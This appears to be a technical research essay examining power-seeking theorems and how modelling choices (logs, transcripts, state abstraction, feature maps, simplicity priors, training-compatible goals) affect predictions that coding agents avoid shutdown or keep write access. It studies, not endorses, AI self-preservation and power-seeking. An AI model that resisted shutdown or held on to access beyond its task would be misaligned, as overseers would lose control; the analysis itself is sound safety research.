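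Ofer and Turner agreed on the mathematics, but Ofer thought it absurd that attaching a harmless logger to an environment could make instrumental convergence disappear. Turner thought this should be expected, because the logger changes which goals are possible, and most of the new ones are about the log. In effect, Turner's second reply makes the prediction of instrumental convergence depend on real goals mostly ignoring the log. That is plausible for most software tasks, but it is an assumption about goals that the theorems don't justify. Ofer's remedy, giving more weight to reward functions with short descriptions, was also an assumption about goals.

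### The security camera

Ofer also asked why a log should be a special case. If a robot is in a room with a security camera and the state includes the recorded video, the video preserves the robot's actions as well as a log would, and it isn't a contrived addition to the model. A sufficiently detailed physical state might preserve the actions even without a recording device. If the state gives the position of every atom, and the laws of motion can be run backwards, one can in principle work out what the robot did.

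Turner answered that the camera differs from the log because the robot's choices no longer affect the video once it is destroyed, so the usual argument for avoiding destruction applies. The tree would stay even only if the log kept recording the choices of an agent that no longer exists.

Ofer replied with the example of a robot shut in a box. The robot's choices still move things inside the box, so the complete state still depends on those choices. If the box is a tiny part of the world, the robot affects everything outside about as little as a dead robot would, yet the tree branches as evenly as before.

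Both cases occur in software. If *exit* ends the agent's own process, the agent sends no more commands and the log stops, as with Turner's destroyed robot. This is the case with 1, 9 and 9 logs. If an administrator instead revokes the agent's key but leaves the process running, the agent can keep sending requests, and the server refuses and records each one. This is the case of Ofer's box, with 9, 9 and 9 logs. The agent can no longer change anything on the server, but it has lost nothing as measured by the number of possible logs. An analyst who wants to know whether agents tend to protect their credentials can't use independent rewards over such logs, because that model leaves out the ability to change things on the server, which is what makes credentials useful.

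### When the agent sees a transcript

Turner's first reply is harder to defend for language-model agents, because their input often includes a log by design. In *STAPO* (2026), which presents a method for training such agents, the prompt at each step contains the current observation and earlier observations and actions. *Hista and Numca* (2026) describes text generation in finer steps. Each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the state consists of all the tokens so far, including the prompts. The same vocabulary is available in every state, so the states form Ofer's tree, except that generation can stop.

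So if the agent's input defines the model, the theorems imply almost no tendencies in it. But it isn't clear that the input should define the model. The theorems use one set of states for what the agent sees, what determines the possible next events, and what rewards depend on. For an agent that reads a transcript of a larger system, these can be three different things.

Given a long enough transcript of what the agent has seen and done, one can put probabilities on the next result. But those probabilities depend on things the transcript may not show, such as other users' jobs or a permission that an administrator changed an hour ago. They are also unlikely to match between two branches exactly enough for one branch to contain a copy of the other. Two disks with different contents can also produce the same transcript, so a reward function over transcripts can't distinguish them, even if a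 grader who inspects the disks can.

Researchers who train these agents already use different encodings of the state. Many of their methods compare the results of different actions taken in the same state, so the researchers have to decide when two states are the same. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) compares the environment's states without the history. Many of these states recur across several attempts at one task, and sometimes within a single attempt, as when the agent returns to the same page of search results in a simulated web shop.

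*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that two steps can share a current state but have different histories. The model then receives different prompts at those steps, so comparing them may bias the training. Comparing only steps with the same state and history would be ideal, but these were rare in the recorded attempts. The same environment therefore has a state diagram with loops and rejoining paths when the history is left out, and one that is close to a tree when it is included.

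*BLPO* (2026) uses two encodings in one system. To assign credit to actions, it describes each situation by the type of task, the conditions the agent has already met and some relations among the conditions it could meet next. The agent never receives this description as input, so an analyst told to use "the agent's encoding" would have to ask which part of the system was meant.

Even the end of a text can be modelled as one state or many. *Hista and Numca* treats each finished text as its own terminal state, where a text finishes with a special end token or at a maximum length. If the vocabulary is *a*, *b* and *end*, and texts can be at most three tokens long, there are 15 finished texts: one that is just *end*, seven that begin with *a* and seven that begin with *b*. With independent rewards, stopping immediately is optimal one time in 15, which looks like a tendency to keep writing.

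*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) models the same process slightly differently. The reward for the text comes from the action of ending it, and the end token leads to a terminal state with no reward. If every text leads to the same terminal state, all finished texts have the same long-run record, so Theorem 6.13 implies nothing about when to stop. Both descriptions work for training a model, but only one of them appears to show that language models tend to avoid stopping, so that result is weak evidence that they do.

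Designers also faced this kind of choice before language models. In *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, Hutter (2008) called extracting a suitable state from raw observations "an art performed by human designers" and proposed a criterion for automating it. Turner is right that the resulting encoding is a fact about a particular system. However, a language-model agent has several such encodings, and they support different conclusions. For a claim about "most reward functions", the most important encoding is the one the rewards depend on, which need not be the agent's input.

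### Goals about histories

Turner later examined how instrumental convergence varies with what rewards depend on. For optimal agents in deterministic environments, he found no convergence when goals are about everything the agent does and sees, strong convergence when they are about only what it sees, and moderate convergence when they are about states.

We can see the pattern by adding two steps to the coding example, with the same three commands available at each. After each command, an open session shows one of three screens, depending on the command. *Read* and *write* sessions have different screens. A closed session shows a blank screen whatever the agent types.

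- If goals can depend on commands as well as screens, there are 9 possible histories after each first action. One can swap the histories after *exit* with those after *read*, so no action has an advantage.
- If goals can depend only on the sequence of screens, *exit* leads to one sequence, and *read* and *write* lead to nine each. *Exit* is the best choice one time in 19.
- If goals are reward functions over states and only the long run matters, what counts is the screen on which the agent ends up. There is one after *exit* and there are three after each of the others, so *exit* is the best choice one time in seven.

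The gap between the last two cases grows with the length of the session. After ten more commands, *read* leads to 59,049 sequences of screens but still only three final screens. In Turner's example, an agent flips one pixel of a 100-by-100 image at each of 50 steps, but flipping a certain pixel first permanently ends the agent's influence over the image. Only one sequence of images is then possible, compared with 10^196 if the agent flips a different pixel first.

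These groups overlap. The group of goals that may depend on the agent's commands also includes goals that ignore them, though the other goals in the group vastly outnumber these. An agent that cares only about the final state of a file therefore behaves the same way whichever group its goal is counted in. The ranking describes what "most" means when different kinds of goal count as possible, and it can't by itself predict what a given agent will do.

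Software agents get more than one kind of instruction and reward. A reward for passing tests depends mainly on the state of the files. A rule against training models on a login machine concerns an action, and a reviewer who grades the whole transcript can consider both. None of these resembles a random assignment of values to histories, so the absence of convergence in Turner's first case gives little reason to expect the same of these agents. His moderate result for states is closer to the reward for passing tests, although it still counts far more reward functions than anyone would write. Turner has since called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals, because rewards in training mainly shape how the model changes.

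### Dreamland

Adding detail can also favour shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other but never leave. These states could stand for harmless internal activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its futures contain copies of those available elsewhere. By the theorems' reasoning, most reward functions then favour entering Dreamland.

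In the coding example, suppose *exit* lets the agent choose one of six closing records, each a lasting state. Of the twelve lasting states, six now follow *exit*, two follow *read* and four follow *write*. In the long run, *exit* is optimal half the time, *read* a sixth of the time and *write* a third of the time. POWER after *exit* rises from 1/2 to 6/7, which is more than the 4/5 after *write*.

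The new model fits the theorems better than the old one. In the old model, *exit* took the agent straight to its final state, so Proposition 6.9 couldn't be used to compare it with the other actions. In the new model, all three actions lead to an intermediate state first, so the proposition applies at every discount rate, and *exit* is optimal at least as often as *write* for most distributions. Corollary 6.14 still holds, since each closing record is optimal only one time in twelve, but the agent can now avoid any particular record and still choose *exit*.

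Extra endings add options only when the agent can choose between them, as it can here with the records. If the system picked one of the six records at random, *exit* would be worth the average of their rewards. The agent would prefer *exit* if that average beat the best of the other six rewards, which happens only about 3% of the time. Splitting the ending would then have made *exit* less attractive than it was as a single state.

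Real endings often do allow this. A Unix shell can exit with any status number from 0 to 255. If the state includes that number, *exit* leads to 256 lasting states, and with independent rewards it is optimal 256 times out of 262, or about 98% of the time. An agent that ends by writing a closing message has far more possible endings. These counts are not good evidence that coding agents are inclined to stop.

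Thorstad presents Dreamland as a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. They can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the threat by teaching agents about such a place. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but he argues that it gives up the style of counting that made shutdown look unattractive. If a thousand dream states are worth no more to the agent than one shutdown state, we can infer little about whether the agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

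Turner's remarks on the ghost commit him to the first answer for any agent whose rewards distinguish the extra endings. He can add that existing agents' rewards don't. Thorstad's proposed fix would then require the agent both to know about Dreamland and to have goals that vary as much between kinds of sheep-counting as between versions of a file. If the agent's reward depends only on the outcome in the repository, six closing records are worth the same as one, and the chances go back to 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

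The second answer leaves a defender more options than Thorstad allows. A defender can still count outcomes, but count only differences that matter under plausible goals. Six closing records might then count as one outcome, while four versions of a file still count as four. This is reasonable, but the same rule has to apply to both sides of the comparison. If all four versions pass the same tests and the agent's goal concerns only the tests, they also count as one outcome, and *write* loses its advantage in the original model.

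## Removing detail from the state: features and summaries

Nobody can apply the theorems to a repository byte by byte, because a single ten-kilobyte file has more than 10^24,000 possible contents. An analyst has to work with summaries such as "has write access" or "the tests pass". The analyst can replace the full states with summaries, and predict the next summary from the current one and the agent's action. Alternatively, the analyst can keep the full states and use summaries only to describe what the agent's reward depends on. Replacing the states is much more demanding.

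### When merged states behave alike

Suppose an agent has a commit ready to push. If git has a cached access token, the push succeeds. If it doesn't, the server rejects it and nothing changes until the agent logs in, which caches a token.

An analyst who merges these two situations into one state, *ready*, has to choose a single probability that a push succeeds. If half of all sessions start with a token, the analyst might choose 1/2. In the merged model, an agent that pushes up to three times then succeeds with probability 7/8. The actual probability is still 1/2, because an agent without a token fails every time.

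The merged model also misrepresents the login, which leads from *ready* to *ready* and so looks like a wasted step. An analyst using this model would conclude that agents have no reason to acquire credentials, because the merge removed the only difference a credential makes.

A merged model needs weights for how much each original state contributes to its rewards and transitions, as Hanna's lecture slides explain. For *ready*, the right weights depend on history, because the chance that a token is cached drops from 1/2 to 0 after one refusal. *ready* is therefore not a state in the MDP sense. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the result of such merging as a partially observable MDP in which the agent observes the summary.

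The weights don't matter if the merged states behave alike. The exact version of this condition is called bisimulation. Two states s and t can belong to the same group only if they have the same reward and, for every action a and every group G,

the total probability of moving from s into G under a = the total probability of moving from t into G under a.

The states may lead to different members of G, as long as they lead to G equally often. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a room with dirty dishes, where one can ignore the wallpaper and group observations by where the dishes are and how dirty they are.

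*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that starts from any rough grouping of states and splits it only as far as necessary. To illustrate, suppose that in the example model the tests fail at the start and pass only in W1 and W2, and the reward depends only on the tests.

1. Start with two groups, *pass* (W1 and W2) and *fail* (the other eight states).
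2. W can reach *pass* in one step and no other failing state can, so W needs its own group.
3. S can reach W and none of the remaining states can, so S needs its own group too.
4. The other six (E, R, R1, R2, W3 and W4) lead only to one another, so they can stay together.

The reduced model has four states. "The tests fail" was not a valid state by itself because it described both W, where one more edit can fix the tests, and E, where nothing can.

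Bisimulation compares actions by name, so the grouping above requires renaming some of them. MDP homomorphisms, which Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, developed into a general framework, allow this. A homomorphism consists of a map f from states to summary states and, for each state s, a map g_s that translates its actions. *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms* states the two conditions:

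- R′(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s, a)
- T′(f(s), g_s(a), f(t)) = the sum of T(s, a, u) over all states u with f(u) = f(t)

R and T are the rewards and transition probabilities of the full model, and R′ and T′ are those of the summary. If one machine starts Python 3 with the command `python` and another with `python3`, a homomorphism can treat the two commands as the same action. If actions have to keep their names, the definition reduces to ordinary bisimulation (*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, 2026). An optimal policy for the summary translates back into an optimal policy for the full model, and *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020) relies on this property.

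### Looser ways of merging

A planner can often merge more states than this. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts the ways of merging states into five kinds. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each kind preserves and whether an optimal plan in the reduced model is always optimal in the full one.

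| What merged states must agree on | Is the plan still optimal? |
|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions between groups (bisimulation) | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action under optimal play | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

The paper's example is a grid world whose state records a colour, a counter and two coordinates. A planner that preserves the optimal value of every action can drop the counter. One that preserves only the best action and its value can also drop the colour. One that preserves only the best action can drop one of the coordinates too, but planning with the remaining state then gives a worse policy.

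All five kinds assume a particular reward function, whereas the power-seeking theorems compare many. If W3 has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, even bisimulation lets the analyst merge the closed session with both reports. The merged model is useless for any reward function that gives R1 a higher reward than E, so a summary has to be valid for every reward function the analyst means to count.

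The transitions alone don't determine which summary to use. If all ten states have the same reward, the coarsest valid model is a single state that the agent never leaves. Similarly, according to *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), bisimulation methods in machine learning may struggle when rewards are sparse or unavailable, and the learned representation can collapse.

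An analyst who merges states also decides which reward functions count. Suppose the four versions of the file become one state, *edited*. The transitions are still exactly right, but *write* now leads to one lasting state and *read* to two. With independent rewards, *read* is optimal in the long run with probability 1/2, and *exit* and *write* with probability 1/4 each. This model is correct for agents that don't care which version of the file they leave behind, and it reverses the original ranking of *read* and *write*.

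### Turner's feature maps

Turner kept the full states and simplified only the rewards. He granted that the theorems count reward functions nobody would write, since no designer gives a trillion states a trillion unrelated values. Designers reward things they can observe, such as points scored. He therefore used a feature map, which turns each state s into a short list of numbers, feat(s), and made the reward a weighted sum of them:

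R(s) = α₁ × feat₁(s) + α₂ × feat₂(s) + …

The orbit of a reward function now consists of the reward functions we get by reassigning the weights α among the features, instead of values among the states.

In his first example, an agent starts between two branches of a small grid and can stop on any square. The left branch has a blank square and a triangle, and the right branch has a blank square, a circle and a star. If each square has its own reward, there are three places to stop on the right and two on the left. The three on the right can contain only one full copy of the two on the left, so n is 1, and Turner and Tadepalli's n-to-1 result guarantees only that at least half of every orbit favours going right or ties.

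If the features record only which shape the agent is standing on, the blank squares no longer count as separate options, because they have no features and are available on both sides. Swapping the triangle's weight with the circle's or the star's gives two copies, which raises the guarantee to 2/3.

That 2/3 includes ties. With weights of 1, 1 and −1, going right is strictly better only in the arrangement where the triangle has −1, and the other two arrangements are ties. If all three weights are negative, the agent wants a blank square and doesn't care which side it is on.

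Turner also gave a condition under which a symmetry between states carries over to features. For example, one relabelling swaps the two blank squares and swaps the triangle with the circle. We can relabel a square and then read off its features, or read off the original square's features and then swap "triangle" with "circle". If both orders give the same features for every square, then swapping the weights has the same effect as swapping the squares, and the theorems apply to the weights.

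The condition fails in another of his grids, where the features are the coordinates x and y. The agent can stop at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1) if it goes left, and at (1, 0) or (1, 1) if it goes right. The grid is symmetric as a diagram of states. But the only way to relabel the features is to swap x with y, which turns (−1, 0) into (0, −1), a point that isn't on the right.

The tendency also disappears. If both weights are −1, the best stop on the left is worth 2 and the best on the right is worth −1. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so going left is better throughout the orbit. Going right is better throughout the orbit if both weights are 1. So neither direction is favoured for most weights in the theorems' sense. Flipping the signs of the weights would restore the symmetry, but the definition of an orbit only allows reassigning the existing weights.

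Measures of resource use, such as the changes in disk and memory use, behave like these coordinates. Cleaning up a server lowers one or both, and deploying a new service raises one or both. An agent penalized equally for disk and memory use will clean up, and swapping the two penalties doesn't change that.

A feature map can also greatly weaken a tendency without removing it. In Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli first let the reward depend on the whole final screen. The guaranteed ratio in favour of leaving the first room is then enormous, roughly the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't. When the reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds, the ratio falls to 3 to 1. An agent that stays can finish with the key or nothing, while one that leaves can finish with a sword, a torch, an amulet or nothing.

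### Two summaries of the coding session

Suppose again that the reward depends only on the tests, which pass only in W1 and W2. The reward gives one weight to passing tests and another to failing tests. If passing has the higher weight, *write* is the only optimal action. If failing has the higher weight, all three actions tie, because each can lead to a state where the tests fail forever. So at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, *write* is the only optimal action under one arrangement of the weights, and neither of the other actions is the only optimal one under any arrangement.

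The original symmetry between *read* and *write* no longer holds after this reduction. The relabelling that swaps R1 with W1 leaves W3 unchanged, so W3 still fails its tests, whereas swapping the features would make it pass. *Write* has the advantage for the simpler reason that it can lead to every test result *read* can, and one more. Turner's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is often easier to list the feature values each action can produce and compare the lists.

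Now suppose the reward depends only on whether the session is open. *Exit* is optimal if closed has the higher weight, and *read* and *write* tie for best if open does. The ratio favoring staying open over exiting is therefore exactly 1 to 1, whereas it was at least 6 to 1 when each of the six open lasting states and the one closed state had its own reward. Turner noted the same effect with a feature map that records only whether an agent is alive or dead, where a tendency of at least 1,000 to 1 can shrink to 1 to 1.

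The table compares the two summaries with the original model in the long run, taking either order of the two weights as equally likely.

| What the reward depends on | Chance that exit, read, write is optimal | Chance that it is the only optimal action |
|---|---|---|
| The particular lasting state | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 | 1/7, 2/7, 4/7 |
| Whether the tests pass | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0, 0, 1/2 |
| Whether the session is open | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0, 0 |

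The middle column uses Turner and colleagues' definition of optimality probability, which counts every tied action as optimal. By that definition, *write* is certain to be optimal when only the tests matter, but half the time it is only tied and the agent has no reason to prefer it. The certainty therefore overstates the agent's tendency to edit files.

When outcomes tie for the highest reward, an agent's choice depends on something other than its reward. In the Montezuma's Revenge analysis, the idealised agent picks at random among all the final screens with the highest reward. The number of screens then matters again, because most screens that show an empty inventory lie outside the first room. Under the same rule, the agent in the coding example would pick at random among the five lasting states with failing tests, so it would exit 1/5 of the time, read 2/5 of the time and write 2/5 of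 the time.

A trained agent is more likely to follow its habits. Turner and Tadepalli point out that learned policies tend to stay in the first room when there is no reward signal. They add that swapping the reward weights cannot change this, because an all-zero reward stays the same after every swap. A coding agent with nothing left to gain might habitually end its turn.

The encoding of the features also matters. Suppose the reward has one weight for passing tests and one for an open session. *Exit* then gives the features (0, 0), *read* gives (0, 1), and *write* gives (0, 1) or (1, 1). If both weights are −1, *exit* is optimal throughout the orbit, so there is no guarantee against exiting.

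But the same information can be recorded with three labels: closed, open with failing tests, and open with passing tests. If each label has its own weight, *write* can reach two labels and *exit* only one, so *write* beats *exit* by at least 2 to 1. This guarantee comes from allowing weights to be swapped freely among the three labels, which is partly a claim about which weights are plausible.

### Summarising a real codebase

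Exact merging removes little detail from a real codebase. Two repositories that both pass their tests can respond differently to the same edit, because only one has a function that depends on the changed line. To predict test results through any series of edits, a summary has to keep nearly all the code that the tests run, and can drop little more than comments, formatting and files that no test reads. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, make the general point that exact abstraction has nothing to merge when no two situations are exactly alike.

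An alternative is to merge nearly identical states and accept a small loss. There are also looser exact definitions, and *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) proves that its own is strictly less demanding than both bisimulation and homomorphisms. These methods are useful for planning, but an approximate model can't provide the exact copies that the theorems require.

How much this matters depends on how often actions have equal or nearly equal values. If a merged model's estimate of each action's value is off by at most δ, it can rank two actions in the wrong order only when their true values are within 2δ of each other. That is rare when rewards are independent and δ is small. But when the reward depends only on the tests, the actions in the coding example tie exactly for half of the orderings, and even a tiny error will then make one action look better than the other.

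A summary that only describes the reward doesn't have to predict its own next value. To compare two actions in the long run, an analyst needs to know which long-run feature averages the agent can achieve after each. If the averages available after one action contain a copy of those available after the other, the swap argument works on the weights, however complicated the underlying code is.

Suppose an analyst uses this method to show that coding agents tend to keep write access, and assumes that the reward depends only on the tests. The analyst needs to check that assumption against how people will judge the agent. If a reviewer also grades the size of the change, two versions that pass the tests can have different rewards, so the list of features must include size as well.

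What the agent can bring about with and without write access depends on the real repository. If the tests are failing and only the agent can fix them, keeping access leaves two possible results, passing or failing tests, while giving it up leaves only failing tests. If the agent can instead send a patch to a maintainer who reliably merges it, both results are available either way, and write access adds no others. A summary that records "has write access" but not "a maintainer will merge patches" would not distinguish these cases, much as *ready* left out the cached token.

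Lastly, the analyst has to check which goals make the agent prefer to keep its access and which leave it indifferent. Suppose the agent has finished its task, the tests pass, and nobody else will change the code. With write access, the agent can leave the tests passing or break them. Without it, the tests keep passing. Keeping access is still optimal for every ordering of the two weights, so the theorem's conclusion holds. But only an agent that prefers failing tests does better by keeping access, while one that prefers passing tests does equally well without it. If other people's edits might later break the tests, the second agent also has a reason to keep access, but the analyst will miss this reason if the summary leaves those people out.

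## Which reward functions are counted

The theorems count every reassignment of a reward function's values equally, whether or not anyone would give an agent the resulting goal. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be likelier to specify some of these reward functions than others. In the ten-state model, a reward of 1 for leaving report R1 has the same weight as a reward of 1 for the single step the agent spends in W. The first could be a real task, but it is hard to imagine anyone asking for the second.

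Turner, who posts online as TurnTrout, compares the results to a Minesweeper board where, for every tile, either the tile or its mirror image across the diagonal has a mine. The mines can't all be on the right, because some tiles on the left have mirror images that are also on the left. But a player who knows where the mines are can still avoid them all. Similarly, the theorems rule out an orbit in which the members that favour fewer options outnumber those that favour more, but they don't determine which member a designer will pick.

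### When the analyst knows something about the task

Suppose someone asks a coding agent for a security review, which it can deliver as report R1 without editing any files. An analyst is 90% sure that the reward is 1 for R1 and 0 for every other state. For the remaining 10%, the analyst has no idea what the reward is and assumes independent uniform rewards. In the long run, each action is then optimal with probability

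- *write*: 0.1 × 4/7, or about 6%
- *read*: 0.9 + 0.1 × 2/7, or about 93%
- *exit*: 0.1 × 1/7, or about 1%

This doesn't contradict the theorems. The orbit of the analyst's belief contains ten beliefs, one for each state that could take R1's place. *Write* is optimal more often than *read* under eight of them, and the analyst holds one of the other two.

Under the original belief, POWER is 0.97 after *read*, 0.08 after *write* and 0.05 after *exit*. By the formal definition, reading the files therefore counts as more POWER-seeking than getting write access, even though reading leads to half as many lasting states.

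The reversal also occurs when the analyst is much less confident. *Read* is optimal more often than *write* once the probability of the R1 task exceeds 2/9, or about 22%. If the analyst is instead 90% sure that the task is to produce file version W1, *write* is optimal 96% of the time, but mainly because the task requires an edit rather than because the agent could have written many other versions.

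### The rewards that train coding agents

Developers can reward a coding agent using unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. They can also use a grader, often another language model, that scores the work against written criteria, or a preference model, which is trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer.

A reward based on unit tests must give the same value to any two outcomes that leave the same code. The ten-state model has five versions of the code to test, the original and the four new ones. The closed session and both reports leave the original in place. Each version can pass or fail, so there are 32 possible reward functions.

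- If the original fails and at least one new version passes, *write* is the only optimal action. This covers 15 reward functions.
- If the original passes and every new version fails, *write* is worse than the other two actions. This covers one.
- In the other 16 cases, all three actions tie.

*Write* is ahead by 15 to 1 in this count, but that lead does not come from the swap argument. A reward of 1 for W1 and 0 elsewhere has an orbit of ten members, and a test suite can produce only four of them, one for each version of the file. *Write* is optimal for all four because no other action changes the code. Someone who knows that the tests already pass can discard the 15 cases that favour *write*.

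Graders and preference models can distinguish more outcomes, and a preference model can give every transcript its own score. The full orbit of such a reward function may be as large as any in the original theorems, but most of its members are unlike the function a developer would train. People tend to rate nearly identical reports similarly, and a model trained on their ratings should do the same. Most members of the orbit assign scores without regard to similarity, so a report and a copy with one comma moved could receive very different scores.

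### Reassignments that stay plausible

Turner and Tadepalli allow for a restricted set of reward functions, counting only the allowed functions in each orbit. Their n-to-1 result still holds if, whenever an allowed function favours the smaller group of outcomes, each of the n swaps turns it into another allowed function. TurnTrout had applied the same condition in an earlier post to the objectives that people might plausibly specify.

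Suppose a firm uses the coding agent for audits and occasional small fixes. Its three plausible reward functions give 1 to R1, R2 and W1 respectively. *Read* is then optimal for two of them and *write* for one. The usual swap turns the reward for R2 into a reward for W2, which isn't one of the three, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the firm also wants W2, each action is optimal for two reward functions, and the theorem's inequality holds again as a tie.

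Turner notes that counting more objectives as plausible can help or hurt the argument. Adding objectives that favour the larger group can help, because more of the swaps may then produce a plausible objective. But each added objective that favours the smaller group needs swaps of its own, and those must also produce plausible objectives.

Turner's main examples are video games in which an agent's reward is a weighted sum of resources. In the first, a training process produces an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, and the reward depends on the resources the agent holds at the end of the game. Turner varies the weights and keeps the opponent and training method fixed.

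- If every weight is zero, training changes nothing, and the randomly initialised agent soon loses.
- If every weight is negative, the agent learns to throw its resources away and collect no more. Once it has done that, training is indifferent to whether it loses the game.
- If at least one weight is positive, the agent learns to gather as much of that resource as it can, and for that it has to survive.

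The second example uses Minecraft, a game about mining and building. The reward weights the amounts of iron ore and coal in chests near the starting point after two days of game time. With zero weights, the agent again has no tendency to gain power. With only negative weights, the agent doesn't hoard ore, and otherwise gets too little signal to learn much. With a positive weight, an agent from a good enough training process tends to stay alive.

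Reassigning the weights never changes how many of them are positive, so each orbit lies entirely within one of these cases. In Turner's positive case, every member of an orbit leads to gathering, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the reassigned weights are plausible. But the result then comes from the sign of the weights and the usefulness of staying alive, rather than from a count of how many members lead to gathering. Turner says that this part of the analysis adds nothing we couldn't have worked out without the theorems.

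Software rewards often mix signs. A developer might reward passing tests and charge for GPU-hours. Swapping the two weights gives an agent that earns reward by using up GPU-hours and loses it by passing tests, and no developer would want that. If the developer rewards two separate test suites, though, swapping their weights gives another sensible reward. Turner expects people's ways of specifying objectives to be flexible enough for the condition to hold in the appropriate situations. That seems right for swaps between tasks of the same kind, but not for swaps between a task and a cost. (The feature map raises a separate question, about whether swapping features matches a real symmetry of the environment.)

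### Weighting rewards by simplicity

Turner argued against the hope that simple reward functions are mostly harmless and that only contrived ones make it optimal to keep options open. He used a simplicity prior, which gives each reward function a probability of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

1. Take a reward function for which the action with fewer options is optimal, and the shortest program that computes it.
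2. Add some code that swaps the states before the program looks up their rewards. Call the length of this extra code C bits.
3. The longer program computes a reward function for which the action with more options is optimal. Its probability is at least 2^(−C) times that of the original.
4. Different originals produce different swapped versions, so one can add up all the probabilities. The total probability that keeping options open is strictly optimal is at least 2^(−C) times the total probability of the reward functions one started with.

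The guarantee is weak even when C is small. If C is 15, the guaranteed ratio is 1 to 32,768. Turner thought the true ratio was much higher, because many different swaps would work and a reward function that favours more options may have a short program of its own. He said he couldn't prove that keeping options open is at least as likely as not, because the choice of programming language might give the opposite kind of reward function an especially short program.

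Turner first described C as independent of the environment, but later corrected this. The extra code finds a suitable swap by trying every relabelling and checking each one against the theorem's conditions. This requires a description of the environment, whose length counts towards C, so the guarantee gets weaker as the environment gets more complex. If a repository and its tools take a megabyte to describe, C is over eight million.

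The search is sometimes unnecessary. There are only 9,495 ways to swap some of ten states in pairs, so 14 bits are enough to pick any one of them from a list. In a real repository, a short rule such as "swap the two branches" might also be enough. Whether such a rule exists depends on how regular the repository is, and irregularity is also why exact copies are rare.

A simplicity prior can also cancel out the advantage of having more outcomes. Suppose each possible reward function gives 1 to a single lasting state, and that "the closed session", "a report" and "a version of the file" are equally long to encode. Specifying which of the two reports takes one more bit, and specifying which of the four versions takes two. Each report then has half the weight of the closed session, and each version has a quarter. The two reports together have the same weight as the closed session, as do the four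 versions together, so *exit*, *read* and *write* are each optimal a third of the time, instead of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 under a uniform prior.

Picking one of n similar outcomes generally takes about log₂ n bits, so a simplicity prior divides the weight of each by n. Turner's argument therefore shows that such a prior can't rule out goals that favour keeping options open, but not that these goals remain more common.

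### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, replace the full set of reward functions with those consistent with the agent's training. They assume that the agent learns a goal in training and represent that goal as a reward function, which may differ from the training reward. The training-compatible goal set consists of every reward function under which the trained agent acts optimally in each state it visited during training.

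One example is CoinRun, a platform game in which training rewards the agent for reaching a coin. The coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the rewards the agent receives. When experimenters moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a state it never visited in training, where one action shuts it down. They argue that training doesn't constrain the rewards of unseen states, so these can be swapped freely and the resulting reward function will still fit the training record. This is meant to satisfy Turner and Tadepalli's condition on plausible rewards.

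The swap exchanges c, the reward for shutdown, with x, the reward for some other state that the agent can keep revisiting. Let V be the discounted number of visits the agent can make to that other state, where a visit at step t counts for γ^(t−1). Rewards can't be negative, and the agent gets c only once.

1. Shutting down is worth γc, and going to the other state is worth at least γxV. If shutting down is strictly the best choice, then c is greater than xV.
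2. If V is greater than 1, c must also be greater than x.
3. After the swap, shutting down is worth γx and going to the other state is worth at least γcV, which is more. Shutting down is no longer optimal.

If there are n such states, there are n different swaps, and the n-to-1 result applies. Leaving ties aside, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit that fit the training record make the agent avoid shutdown.

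If the agent in the ten-state model has never seen any of the states and *exit* counts as shutdown, each of the other six lasting states can serve in the swap, which gives a share of at least 6/7. The agent reaches any of them in two steps and then stays, so V = γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ > 1/2.

#### A reward that comes only once

The 6/7 matches the earlier result that the other lasting states beat *exit* by at least 6 to 1, but the two models treat shutdown differently. In Turner and colleagues' model, a terminal state repeats forever, and so does its reward. Krakovna and Kramar give the reward for shutdown only once, so an agent with a high discount rate gains very little from shutting down.

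With independent uniform rewards and γ = 0.9, *exit* is optimal in about 18% of draws if the closed session gives its reward at every step, but in about one in 72 million if it gives its reward once. The share of 6/7 is only a lower bound, and most of the aversion to shutdown in the second case comes from counting the closed session's reward once instead of at every step.

This is also why the rewards can't be negative. Suppose every state has a reward of −1, as it might if a developer penalized each step to keep the agent quick. Under the one-off convention, the agent receives −1 once more if it takes *exit*, but at every step from then on if it stays. *Exit* is therefore the only optimal action, and reassigning the rewards changes nothing because they are all equal. Under Turner and colleagues' convention, all three actions tie.

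A coding agent often receives its reward only once, when it finishes, whichever outcome it has reached. Neither convention describes this well. If each of the seven outcomes gave its reward only once, *exit* would no longer be at a disadvantage for doing so, and would again be one outcome among seven.

#### A random draw from the goals that fit

Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. They present this as a simplification, but it brings back the equal weighting that the training data were supposed to replace.

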